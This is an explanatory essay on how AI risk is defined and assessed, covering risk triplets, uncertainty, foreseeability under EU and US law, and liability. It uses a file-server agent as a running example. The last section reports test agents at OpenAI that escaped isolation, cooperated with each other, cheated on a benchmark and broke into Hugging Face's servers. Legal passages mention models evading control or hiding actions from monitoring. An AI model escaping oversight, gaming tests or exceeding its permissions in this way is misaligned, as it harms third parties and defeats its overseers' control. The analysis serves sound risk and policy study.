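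The last column is not part of Kaplan and Garrick's definition, and rows 2 and 5 show why they objected to it. The products are identical, but the company would probably survive a loss of $400,000 and might not survive one of $2 million. Kaplan and Garrick would have the assessor add up the frequencies from the bottom of the table to find how often the company should expect a loss of at least a given size. It should expect a loss of $400,000 or more 0.3125 times a year, and leaving out the residual scenario in the last row would barely change that figure. But leaving it out would cut the expected frequency of the worst losses, those of $700,000 or more, by two-thirds, from 0.03 to 0.01 times a year.

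Kaplan and Garrick admitted that the extra row looks like a logical trick, but they thought it was a little more than that because it turns "What about the things you have not thought of?" into a question about a probability, which an assessor can answer from evidence. The assessor always knows that no scenario of this type has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list, and can weigh that evidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Kaplan and Garrick offered no comparable method for estimating the residual scenario's consequence. The $2 million in the table is the assumed value of everything on the server, but something nobody has thought of might do damage elsewhere.

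TU Delft's course text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still describes the row as a common way to account for all the other possibilities. The row did not end the argument, though, since Garrick himself later named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

Kaplan also added a row at the top of the list for *s*₀, the scenario in which everything goes as planned. He advised assessors to begin by describing it very clearly. For the file server, *s*₀ might be that the agent keeps the disk below 80 per cent full and deletes only files that nobody needs. An assessor who wrote that down would soon ask how the agent is supposed to know which files people need.

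### How sure the assessor is

A table like this one leaves out how confident the assessor is in each figure. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by separating two ideas that share the name "probability". A *frequency*, φ, is how often something would happen if one ran the system many times. A *probability* is a degree of belief, so an assessor can assign probabilities to different possible frequencies. Their fuller definition replaces each figure *pᵢ* with a curve *pᵢ*(φ*ᵢ*), which spreads the assessor's belief over the possible frequencies.

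Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the agent would delete the payroll 0.015 times a year or 0.35 times a year. The average is 0.1825, the same as in the table, but the curve shows that the true figure may be much better or much worse. The assessor has years of logs on the attackers, so nearly all the belief about them would be close to 0.1. Kaplan and Garrick therefore rejected the complaint that assessors cannot use probability when they lack data, because they held that the purpose of probability is to handle a lack of data.

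On this view, risk depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox held a rattlesnake that somebody had put there. He would have said that reaching in for his post carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The agent's manufacturer and its customer can disagree about its risk for the same reason. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same risk curves, so they did not think risk was a matter of taste.

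### Aven's definition

In *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016), the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainties about them. Uncertainty replaces the probability used in other definitions. Aven came to these questions through work on offshore oil and gas installations. On an oil platform, there may be gas leaks or blowouts (the events, *A*), these may injure or kill people (the consequences, *C*), and nobody now knows which will occur or how bad they will be (the uncertainty, *U*). The risk is (*A*, *C*, *U*), and it exists whether or not anyone has calculated anything.

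Aven uses a separate triplet, (*C*′, *Q*, *K*), to describe the risk. *C*′ is the consequence the assessor chooses to look at, such as the number of deaths. *Q* is a measure of the uncertainty, usually a probability. *K* is the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong it is. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as their set of triplets, but for Aven the set is one of several tools for describing it. The difference matters in practice because an assessor who treats the set as the risk itself has no reason to ask what is missing from it.

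Aven reports *K* because the same probability can be based on strong or weak knowledge. An analyst can always name a probability, however little they know, and readers may think it reflects more knowledge than it does. Aven lists several factors for judging the strength of knowledge, and the table applies them to three rows of the company's assessment.

| | Attackers, 0.1 a year | Agent deletes payroll, 0.1825 a year | Anything else, 0.02 a year |
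|---|---|---|---|
| How well justified are the assumptions? | Well, if attacks continue at the logged rate | Partly, if the agent behaves as it did in trials | Poorly |
| How much relevant data is there? | Several years of logs | A few hundred trials on a copied server | A month in which nothing unexpected happened |
| Do experts agree? | Largely | On the danger, but not on its size | No |
| Do they understand how it happens? | Yes | Only roughly | No |

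An assessor can give a range instead of a single probability. If the agent's daily chance of deleting the payroll lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, the expected loss lies between $14,600 and $146,000 a year. Aven considers ranges better supported than single figures but less informative. Here, the expected loss from attackers, $40,000, falls inside the range, so the company cannot tell from the range alone which danger to deal with first.

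Aven cites the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator as recommending a definition like his. *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (2025), by Lootz, Bergh and Heide, three specialists at the regulator's successor, reports that knowledge of what AI might do in the industry is limited, and that there is more uncertainty about developing, using and maintaining it than with other technologies. The framework in Aven's *Conceptualizing and characterizing risk* (2026) also covers potential surprises, or "black swans".

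### Safety as less risk and less uncertainty

If risk includes ignorance, then making a system safer should include reducing ignorance, or at least making its safety depend less on what is unknown. The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson made this case in *Principles of Engineering Safety* (2008), arguing that common engineering practices make little sense if their only aim is to lower known probabilities. An engineer who designs a beam to carry several times its expected load is partly guarding against errors in the load estimate or the theory behind it.

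Möller and Hansson sorted safety practices into four groups. Inherently safe design removes a danger altogether, for example by using a material that does not burn. Safety reserves are margins, such as extra strength in a beam. Safe fail means that if a system breaks down, it does so harmlessly. Procedural safeguards include training, inspections and warnings. The advantage of a material that does not burn is clear even without an accurate probability of fire. On this account, safety means reducing both uncertainty and risk in roughly Knight's sense.

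Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied this view to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Including uncertainty matters especially in machine learning, where "risk" is also the technical name for the average loss that training reduces. In the earlier example with two training points, the rules *y* = *x* and *y* = *x*² both reduce that average to zero, so the measured risk is zero even though the uncertainty about other inputs is large.

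Varshney concluded that a low average loss is not always a sufficient goal. The training examples may not resemble the cases the system later meets, and when a system makes only a few very serious decisions, a good average means little to the people affected. He found counterparts in machine learning for all four groups of engineering practice. The counterpart of safe fail is a model that can decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. An agent built this way might ask the manager before deleting a folder unlike any in its trials, but only if it is unsure when it should be.

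### Two recent AI frameworks

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, start from probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that Kaplan and Garrick helped develop for nuclear power. They sort AI risks by whether the assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. ISO 21448's grid for cars also has a place for the unknown, but it classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous rather than by whether the assessors understand them.

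| | Assessors are aware of it | Assessors are not aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand it** | The agent deletes old folders when the disk fills up | The recycle bin stops working on a full disk, which the technicians know but never mentioned |
| **Nobody understands it** | The next version of the agent may choose folders differently, and nobody can say how | No example is possible in advance |

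Each cell calls for different work. Assessors can measure the risks they are aware of and understand. For risks they understand but have overlooked, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use and reviewing assumptions critically, though here a conversation with the technicians would have been enough. For risks they are aware of but do not understand, assessors can model possible scenarios. For risks they are neither aware of nor understand, the advice is to keep looking for new kinds of failure, repeat the assessment, and leave an ample buffer in the estimate of risk. The buffer serves the same purpose as the residual scenario, and its size is just as hard to decide.

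Where there is little history, they also have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example one for each power of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities. The payroll deletion (0.1825 a year) and the attackers (0.1) would then both fall between 0.1 and 1, and the residual scenario one band lower. The assessor could no longer claim to know that the agent is more dangerous than the attackers, which seems right given how little anyone knows about the agent. The framework also requires assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions, so that others can see which estimates are mostly guesswork.

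*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a set of terms and relations that lets computers store and compare records of AI systems and their risks. AIRO also ties risk to uncertainty, defining it as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm. Golpayegani and colleagues contrast this with the AI Act's combination of probability and severity, and with ISO's effect of uncertainty on objectives. AIRO treats both threats and hazards as sources of risk, so a record can include the agent without anyone first deciding whether it is a threat or a hazard.

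AIRO is closer to older definitions of risk than its wording suggests. An AIRO record describes uncertainty by listing sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. The key risk concepts that Golpayegani and colleagues list do not include the strength of the assessor's knowledge. Two companies could enter the same likelihood, one based on years of observation and the other on a guess, and Aven would want the records to show the difference.

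### Ignorance in the accounts

Critics of the residual scenario say that it gives false precision. The 0.02 in the file-server table is invented. If the true figure were ten times lower, the residual scenario would add $4,000 a year to the $125,000 from the listed scenarios, and if it were ten times higher, it would add $400,000. The company cannot tell from one uneventful month which figure is right, because even at 0.2 it would have a 98 per cent chance of such a month. A manager who saw only the total of $165,000 would not realise that a higher figure for the residual scenario could more than triple it.

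Kaplan and Garrick answer that leaving the row out assigns it a probability of zero, which is harder to justify than 0.02. They would also replace the 0.02 with a curve, and Wisakanto and colleagues would use a band. These replies address the argument for dropping the row, but not the argument against adding it to the others. The company would do better to report $125,000 for the scenarios it has listed and state its allowance for others separately, with the range and the reasons for it.

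Another objection is that counting ignorance as part of risk makes every new system risky just because it is new. Supporters of the definition partly accept this, since Kaplan and Garrick held that being aware of a danger makes it less risky. But uncertainty is a risk only if it includes a possible loss. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an heir who does not yet know whether a rich relative has left him $1 million or $2 million faces no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. Similarly, a new agent that can access nothing but a server holding only temporary files poses little risk, however poorly people understand it.

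There is also a good reason to count ignorance against a new system. If only listed scenarios count, the company that investigates least has the shortest list and reports the lowest risk. Counting ignorance lets a company lower its reported risk by finding things out, for example by running those trials on a copied server. The drawback of counting ignorance is more serious where a regulator sets a fixed limit on risk, because a new system might never get the chance to build up the record it needs to pass. Kaplan and Garrick would not have set such a limit, because they thought that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation and that people should compare the costs, benefits and risks of all their options.

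The hardest difficulty with that advice is that decision-makers cannot easily compare states of knowledge. A manager can see that $73,000 is more than $40,000, but has no obvious way to weigh an estimate based on poor knowledge against a smaller one based on good knowledge. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) raised a related objection to rival definitions that treat risk as a state of the world. They said that under such definitions nobody can call a risk high or low, or compare options. Their alternative, uncertainty about the consequences of an activity and the severity of those consequences, was meant to fix this. It allows comparison, but gives no rule for weighing probability against knowledge.

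Aven's *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* suggests a rule that needs no such rate: food counts as safe if the probabilities of bad outcomes are small enough *and* the knowledge behind them is strong enough. The company could apply the same double test to its agent. Somebody would still have to decide how strong the knowledge must be, and the rule does not rank two systems that fail different parts. Kaplan and Garrick would add that ranking can be difficult even when ignorance is not the cause. One system may be more likely to cause small losses and another more likely to cause large ones, and reducing each to a single number to rank them discards much of the information.

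Unlike most other things a manager has to weigh, knowledge is also something the company can often buy more of. Suppose that 300 trials on a copied server cost $5,000. The manager then only has to decide whether a better estimate of the payroll deletion is worth $5,000 when the choice is between losses of tens of thousands of dollars a year, not how to weigh a weak estimate of the deletion against a strong estimate of the attacks. This is harder for the residual scenario, because nobody knows which trials to run.

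## The view that assessment should stop at foreseeable behaviour

A company can always run another trial on a copied server, and if it must account for what it does not know, it will always have a reason to. A law that requires companies to assess AI systems therefore has to say when they may stop. The usual answer is that an assessment must cover the harm that reasonable effort would reveal beforehand and may leave out the rest. People who hold this view accept that unforeseeable harm is still harm and that somebody may have to pay for it, but they deny that a company neglects its duty by leaving such harm out of an assessment.

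Most current AI law follows this view at least in part, but legislators have put the word "foreseeable" in different places, and a few of their rules do not use it.

### The case for a limit

People can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. A company can list every hazard that reasonable effort would reveal, though the work is laborious. Hazards that no reasonable effort would reveal are by definition impossible to list, so a company that leaves them out could not have done better.

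This argument limits which hazards assessors must identify, but not which ones companies must protect against. The company with the file server cannot describe a danger that nobody has thought of, but it can keep a copy of its payroll in another building, which would help against many such dangers.

Testing gives a more practical reason for a limit, because engineers need to know what to test for. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A company could, for example, measure how often its agent deletes the only copy of a record and accept the agent if this happens in fewer than one clean-up in 100,000. It could not set a threshold for a kind of damage it had not thought of.

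Testers need a stopping point even when they are searching for a known kind of damage. If the damage happens with probability *p* on each trial, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. That is 300 trials if the probability is one in 100, and 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. If 300 trials cost $5,000, as assumed earlier, 300,000 trials cost $5 million, and they would probably still miss damage that happens one time in a million.

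Suppose a law required companies to rule out unforeseen harm altogether. If the authorities enforced it, nobody could sell anything, because nobody can show that nothing unforeseen will happen. The law would in effect be a ban, though no legislature had voted for one. If the authorities did not enforce it, companies would copy the same warning into every assessment, saying that the system may behave in unexpected ways. A manager would read the same warning about a spam filter and about an agent with access to the company's bank account, and would learn nothing about how the two differ.

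Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains the Act's advance controls by the principles of precaution and proportionality. Precaution favours a longer search for risks, and proportionality favours a search no more burdensome than the danger justifies. The argument that an impossible duty amounts to a ban also assumes that the product ought to be on sale. People who fear that the most advanced AI systems could do catastrophic damage may think a ban is right until developers can show more, so they would not object to such a duty.

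### What counts as foreseeable

The AI Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, only repeats the phrase. It covers misuse that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This is broader than the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers only human behaviour.

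*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Jonas Schuett, 2022), written while the Act was still a draft, defines a risk as known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen. To prevent evasion, "known" refers to what an organisation could find out with reasonable effort, even if it has not done so, and an entry in a public database of AI incidents would be enough. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not yet happened but people can already identify it.

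Under these definitions, the payroll deletion was foreseeable. If a public database had already recorded another customer losing an archive in the same way, the risk would have counted as known for every company with such an agent, even one that had never checked the database.

It is harder to say how precisely someone has to foresee the harm. The House of Lords considered this in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned one of them badly. The House of Lords treated the explosion as unforeseeable but still held the workmen's employer liable, because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury and the exact way they came about did not matter.

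Under this approach, AI assessments would exclude much less than the phrase "unforeseeable behaviour" suggests. The company would only have to foresee that its agent might delete a record somebody needed, not that it would choose the payroll. Uber would only have had to foresee that its test car might hit a person crossing away from a crosswalk, not how its software would lose track of her. But a broad enough description of the harm ("the system may cause loss") would make every harm foreseeable and remove the limit. The kind of hazard Leveson and Thomas recommend, such as a needed record that exists in a single copy, seems to have about the right level of detail, because it is specific enough to act on and doesn't depend on a particular cause. However, *Hughes* is a negligence case, and EU regulators don't have to follow it.

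### Known and reasonably foreseeable risks

The AI Act defines risk much as Guide 51 does, without reference to foreseeability, but it limits the duty to identify risks. Article 9 requires a provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that a high-risk system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. The provider must also estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse and evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.

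No provider has to do this yet. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the full list of standards was still unpublished after its deadline. The standards should help providers judge how much searching is enough, so for now there is no official measure of "reasonably".

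The European Commission has confirmed that agents fall under the Act's rules for AI systems. Article 9 would probably still not apply to the file-server agent, because clearing disk space is not a listed use and a lost archive is mainly a financial harm.

Article 9 is also limited to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. When governments proposed this wording, Schuett observed that it would narrow the risks providers are responsible for. Read literally, it lets a provider ignore a foreseeable danger that nobody can reduce, even though such a danger might be the best reason to keep a system off the market. This may matter little in practice, because a provider can nearly always reduce a risk slightly by warning people about it.

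The requirement to monitor systems after sale partly makes up for limiting assessment to foreseeable risks. Article 9 requires measures against the risks identified at the first step and does not mention those that monitoring reveals later. But the process repeats, so an unforeseeable risk that causes an accident is a known risk at the next review. Monitoring does not help the people hurt in that first accident, and it helps little where one accident could be a disaster.

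The 2026 amendment also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the specific risks that the Act's requirements address. This seems inconsistent with a duty limited to foreseeable behaviour, unless the drafters meant, following the reasoning in *Hughes*, that a provider can foresee that a model will behave unpredictably without foreseeing how.

### Machines that go on learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation (available on EUR-Lex), which applies from January 2027, has a rule for machines that are designed to work with some autonomy and whose behaviour can change after sale. The manufacturer must assess hazards that might arise during the machine's life if they are foreseeable when it is sold as an "intended evolution" of behaviour that the machine develops for itself.

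A manufacturer might build a warehouse robot that carries pallets and learns its own routes. The manufacturer expects the robot to find shorter routes, some of them close to a walkway, so the assessment should cover that hazard. The robot might also learn that a safety gate opens when it pushes hard enough, and start taking a shortcut through the staff canteen. On this view, the manufacturer had no duty to assess that behaviour if no reasonable engineer would have thought of it.

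The word "intended" might narrow the duty further. A manufacturer that suspected the robot could learn to push gates, but did not want it to, might argue that this evolution was not intended. The argument is weak because the same part of the regulation also requires manufacturers to identify the hazards a machine may generate, and does not limit that requirement to intended evolution.

Another rule in the regulation does not depend on foresight in this way. The control systems of self-evolving machines must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer defined that space as the warehouse floor, the short cut through the canteen breaks the rule whether or not anybody foresaw it. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times, and the manufacturer must prevent it from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change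 could lead to a hazardous situation.

These requirements apply only when people use the machine under conditions that the manufacturer foresaw, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. This restricts the kinds of use covered but not what the robot may learn. Where current technology cannot meet an objective in full, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A duty can therefore be achievable without being limited to foreseeable behaviour, if it sets a boundary and requires the best available effort to keep the machine within it. But the boundary helps only against behaviour that crosses it. If a warehouse robot stacks pallets so high that they fall on somebody, it has not left its task or its space, and the manufacturer would have had to foresee the danger to prevent it.

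The European Union's *Machinery Regulation* (2023) also requires a third party to assess self-evolving systems that perform safety functions, whatever their intended use. According to the regulation, these systems depend on data, are opaque and act with some autonomy, which might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. Software that cannot learn is exempt from this rule.

The 2026 amendment removed most machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will presumably include the AI Act's Article 9 rule on known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so machine makers will then have to follow both kinds of rule.

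### Rules that name the system's own conduct

American states have gone further in describing what an AI system might do by itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The two states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives New York's thresholds as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

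The model must have contributed to the incident in one of three ways. It may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may have acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person had done it. Or it may have evaded the control of its developer or user.

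The bill text from the New York State Senate defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident, even though the rule sounds as if it covers unanticipated behaviour. California and New York both put this limit in the definition itself, so an unforeseeable harm is not a catastrophic risk in either state. Under the EU's AI Act, such a harm is still a risk, but nobody has a duty to identify it.

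Naming the conduct in the statute still matters, because a developer in either state cannot then plausibly argue that nobody had thought a model might evade control. It could argue only that nobody could foresee such an evasion killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. Legislators can thus make a kind of behaviour foreseeable by law, but only if they anticipate it themselves.

The definition does not cover harm from an agent that stays within its permissions. If agents deleted the payroll archives of all 5,000 of a manufacturer's customers on the same day, at a loss of $400,000 each, the damage would come to $2 billion. But an agent that deletes files it has permission to delete has not evaded anyone's control, and a clerk who deleted them by mistake would not have committed a crime.

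The original version of New York's RAISE Act had a wider reporting rule. According to the trade site CIO Dive, developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, which could include a model autonomously acting beyond a user's request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) explains that this version follows California's law more closely, including in some key definitions. Large developers must still assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

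The EU has taken a similar approach to general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety rules that developers of the most capable models can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that the code requires these developers to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and to look for others. As with the list in the American statutes, a developer must therefore assess loss of control even if its own model seems unlikely to cause it.

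For the other risks, assessment again depends partly on what is foreseeable. The AI Act defines the systemic risk of general-purpose AI models partly by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and an example policy on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the same condition. *Safety Security Framework* (2025) treats systemic risks as those that could "reasonably foreseeably" cause large-scale harm. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that developers should consider what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do (its capabilities).

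A named risk is only useful if people agree on what the name means. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, says that legislators and companies refer to loss of control without a shared understanding that anyone could act on. If each developer may choose its own meaning, an assessment of loss of control could be as empty as one written under an open-ended duty.

Rules that apply after an event can cover events that nobody foresaw. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed such a rule in July 2026 in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report ten or more deaths, $100 million of damage, a loss of control, or a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its abilities or actions from monitoring. The Act would also require large developers to be able to slow, suspend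 or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it.

The reporting duty excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The exception is reasonable because testers try to provoke this behaviour, and having to report every success might discourage them. But it might also have excused OpenAI from reporting the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began in a test, though lawyers could argue about whether a test is still structured once the models have left it.

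The exception also affects what other companies can foresee. Under Schuett's definition, a risk is known once it appears in a public record that a company could find with reasonable effort. If developers do not report what their models do in tests, fewer risks enter the public record, and other developers can more easily say they had no warning.

### Liability for what nobody foresaw

The law can treat assessment and liability differently because assessment happens before an accident and liability is decided after it. A court judges harm that has already happened, so it does not need a list of everything that might go wrong. A legislature can therefore let a manufacturer leave unforeseeable harm out of its assessment and still hold the manufacturer liable if that harm occurs.

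The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does this. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product was as safe as people have a right to expect, it must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that results. The maker of the warehouse robot might therefore have had no duty to assess the short cut through the canteen, and still owe compensation to a cook whom the robot hit there.

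The economic argument for this split is that a manufacturer who pays for accidents has a reason to keep searching for flaws, without an official having to decide how much searching is reasonable. Suppose 5,000 companies use the file-server agent, each server needs about 18 clean-ups a year, and a hidden flaw causes a loss in one clean-up in 100,000. The flaw would then cause about 0.91 losses a year across all customers. Finding it takes the $5 million search described earlier, and the table assumes the search succeeds and the repair costs nothing.

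| Damage from each loss | Expected damage per year | Time for the search to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $36,500 | 137 years |
| $400,000 | $365,000 | Nearly 14 years |
| $40 million | $36.5 million | About 50 days |

A manufacturer that had to pay for the damage would probably not search in the first case and certainly would in the third. In the second, its decision would depend on how long it expected to sell the agent. Liability gives too little incentive to search when the damage is more than the manufacturer could pay. A firm worth $50 million loses no more from a $1 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so for the worst harms liability cannot replace a duty to assess.

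The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge, from the time the product went on the market to the time it left their control, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the manufacturer's own knowledge. A manufacturer that keeps updating its agent may keep control of it for years, and it cannot then rely on the state of knowledge at the time of sale. Member states may withhold the defence in some circumstances.

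The defence is hard to reconcile with the passage on unexpected behaviour. If the defect is the particular thing the robot learned, perhaps nobody could have discovered it, and the defence would bring the foreseeability limit back into liability. If the defect is that the manufacturer sold a robot able to learn such things, the manufacturer already knew about it, and the defence would be nearly useless to anyone who sells a system that learns. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

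The payroll company would get nothing under the directive in either case, because the directive compensates only individuals, and only for data that they do not use professionally. The company would have to rely on its contract with the agent's manufacturer. The SAFE AI Act, a draft under discussion in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is easier to determine whether an action was unintended than whether it was foreseeable. The payroll deletion was certainly unintended, but the company would be a customer, not a third party.

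### Calling a harm unforeseeable

Schuett objects that the limit might let a provider cause serious harm and then excuse itself by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. The AI Act would then fail the people it is meant to protect. He also accepts the case for a limit, because providers need to know when they can stop looking for risks. He suggests as a rule of thumb that the greater a risk's potential impact, the more effort a provider must put into foreseeing it, and that it should be extremely difficult to show convincingly that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

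This resembles a negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which requires people to take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its severity. On the figures in the table, the manufacturer would not have to pay for a $5 million search if each loss came to $40,000, but clearly would if each came to $40 million. A provider that skipped the search in the second case could not call the flaw unforeseeable.

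The law also limits the excuse that a behaviour was unforeseen in other ways. Schuett's reading of "known" stops a provider from benefiting because it never looked for a risk. Statutes that name loss of control remove the excuse for that class of harm. Under the AI Act, a change to a system after sale counts as a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that says it did not foresee such a change may avoid blame for the first accident, but it may also have to submit the system for reassessment.

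Schuett's rule is circular in one respect. A provider has to know a risk's potential impact to decide how much effort it deserves, but cannot know the impact of a risk it has not identified. The provider can get round this by looking at what the system can reach. An agent confined to one file server can destroy what is on the server, perhaps $2 million worth on the earlier assumption, while an agent that also controls payments can lose the company's money. The second deserves a longer search, even before anyone has thought of a particular way it could go wrong. But this gives only a rough upper limit on the impact, which is very high for an agent connected to the internet.

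Separately, hindsight makes judgments of foreseeability unfair to providers. The cause of an accident looks obvious afterwards, and a regulator may conclude that any competent engineer would have seen it coming. Providers would then have no legal certainty, because every harm would be judged foreseeable. A dated record of what a provider searched for, and why it stopped, is the best protection against this. It also helps the regulator identify providers that did not search, since they will have little to show.

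The rule works less well when the provider lacked the idea for a test rather than the effort to run it. Emergent misalignment took little effort to find, but before 2025 even experts had no reason to look for it, and spending ten times as much on testing the model's code would probably not have helped. It is unclear whether a risk is foreseeable on Schuett's definition if an easy test would reveal it but nobody has thought of that test. Once the result was public, a developer who repeated the mistake could not have called it unforeseeable.

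## Whether the system itself counts as a threat

The four views differ first on whether an AI system can itself be a threat. This hardly mattered in the file server case, because an assessor could list the agent as a threat source, just as they would a power cut. It matters more when a system works around obstacles, because the assessor must then decide whether to treat it as a faulty machine or an opponent. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. People who agree on nearly all the facts of the intrusion have described it in both ways.

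### Who acts

The Federation of American Scientists traces much of the wider argument about AI to disagreement over who or what is acting. It sorts opinion into three camps and adds that many people hold views from more than one.

The "mirage" camp holds that only humans and institutions act. It sees AI as a limited technology that investors, sellers and users overrate, and compares it most closely to cryptocurrencies and the earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. For the "normal technology" camp, the actor is a person working with AI, or a firm or army that reorganises itself around AI as factories once did around electricity. The "autonomous power" camp holds that the system itself becomes an actor, or enough of one that people can no longer assume its behaviour follows directly from what some human intended.

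That last camp relies partly on an argument about *convergent instrumental goals*. Systems with very different final goals may take similar steps towards them, because access, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. If so, an assessor can expect some harmful steps without knowing a system's final goal.

| Camp | Who acts on the file server | What an assessor would examine |
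|---|---|---|
| Mirage | The manager, and the firm that sold the agent | Whether the agent works as advertised, and why the manager let it delete files |
| Normal technology | The company with the agent working in it | Whether staff check the deletions, and whether they stop checking once the agent seems reliable |
| Autonomous power | People and, increasingly, the agent | What the agent does when somebody locks a folder or tries to switch it off |

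The Federation of American Scientists points out that worries about controlling AI look exaggerated if AI is not an actor, while methods designed for human misuse look incomplete if it is. The camps also combine opinions about how capable AI will become with opinions about who acts, though people can hold these separately. Several commentators on the intrusion, for example, took roughly the position that current models are formidable but only companies act.

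### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct internet access and got the software they needed through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, these controls reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time", which was chiefly that an agent might make network connections that nobody had approved or could trace. The company had not expected agents on separate tasks to start working together.

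The agents were trying to get a better score. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and searched for them there. Many had obtained the right answer by cheating days earlier, but carried on because they had read that the marking system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not, so the effort did nothing for their scores.

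Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data sets. The agents also used accounts belonging to customers of other services and broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

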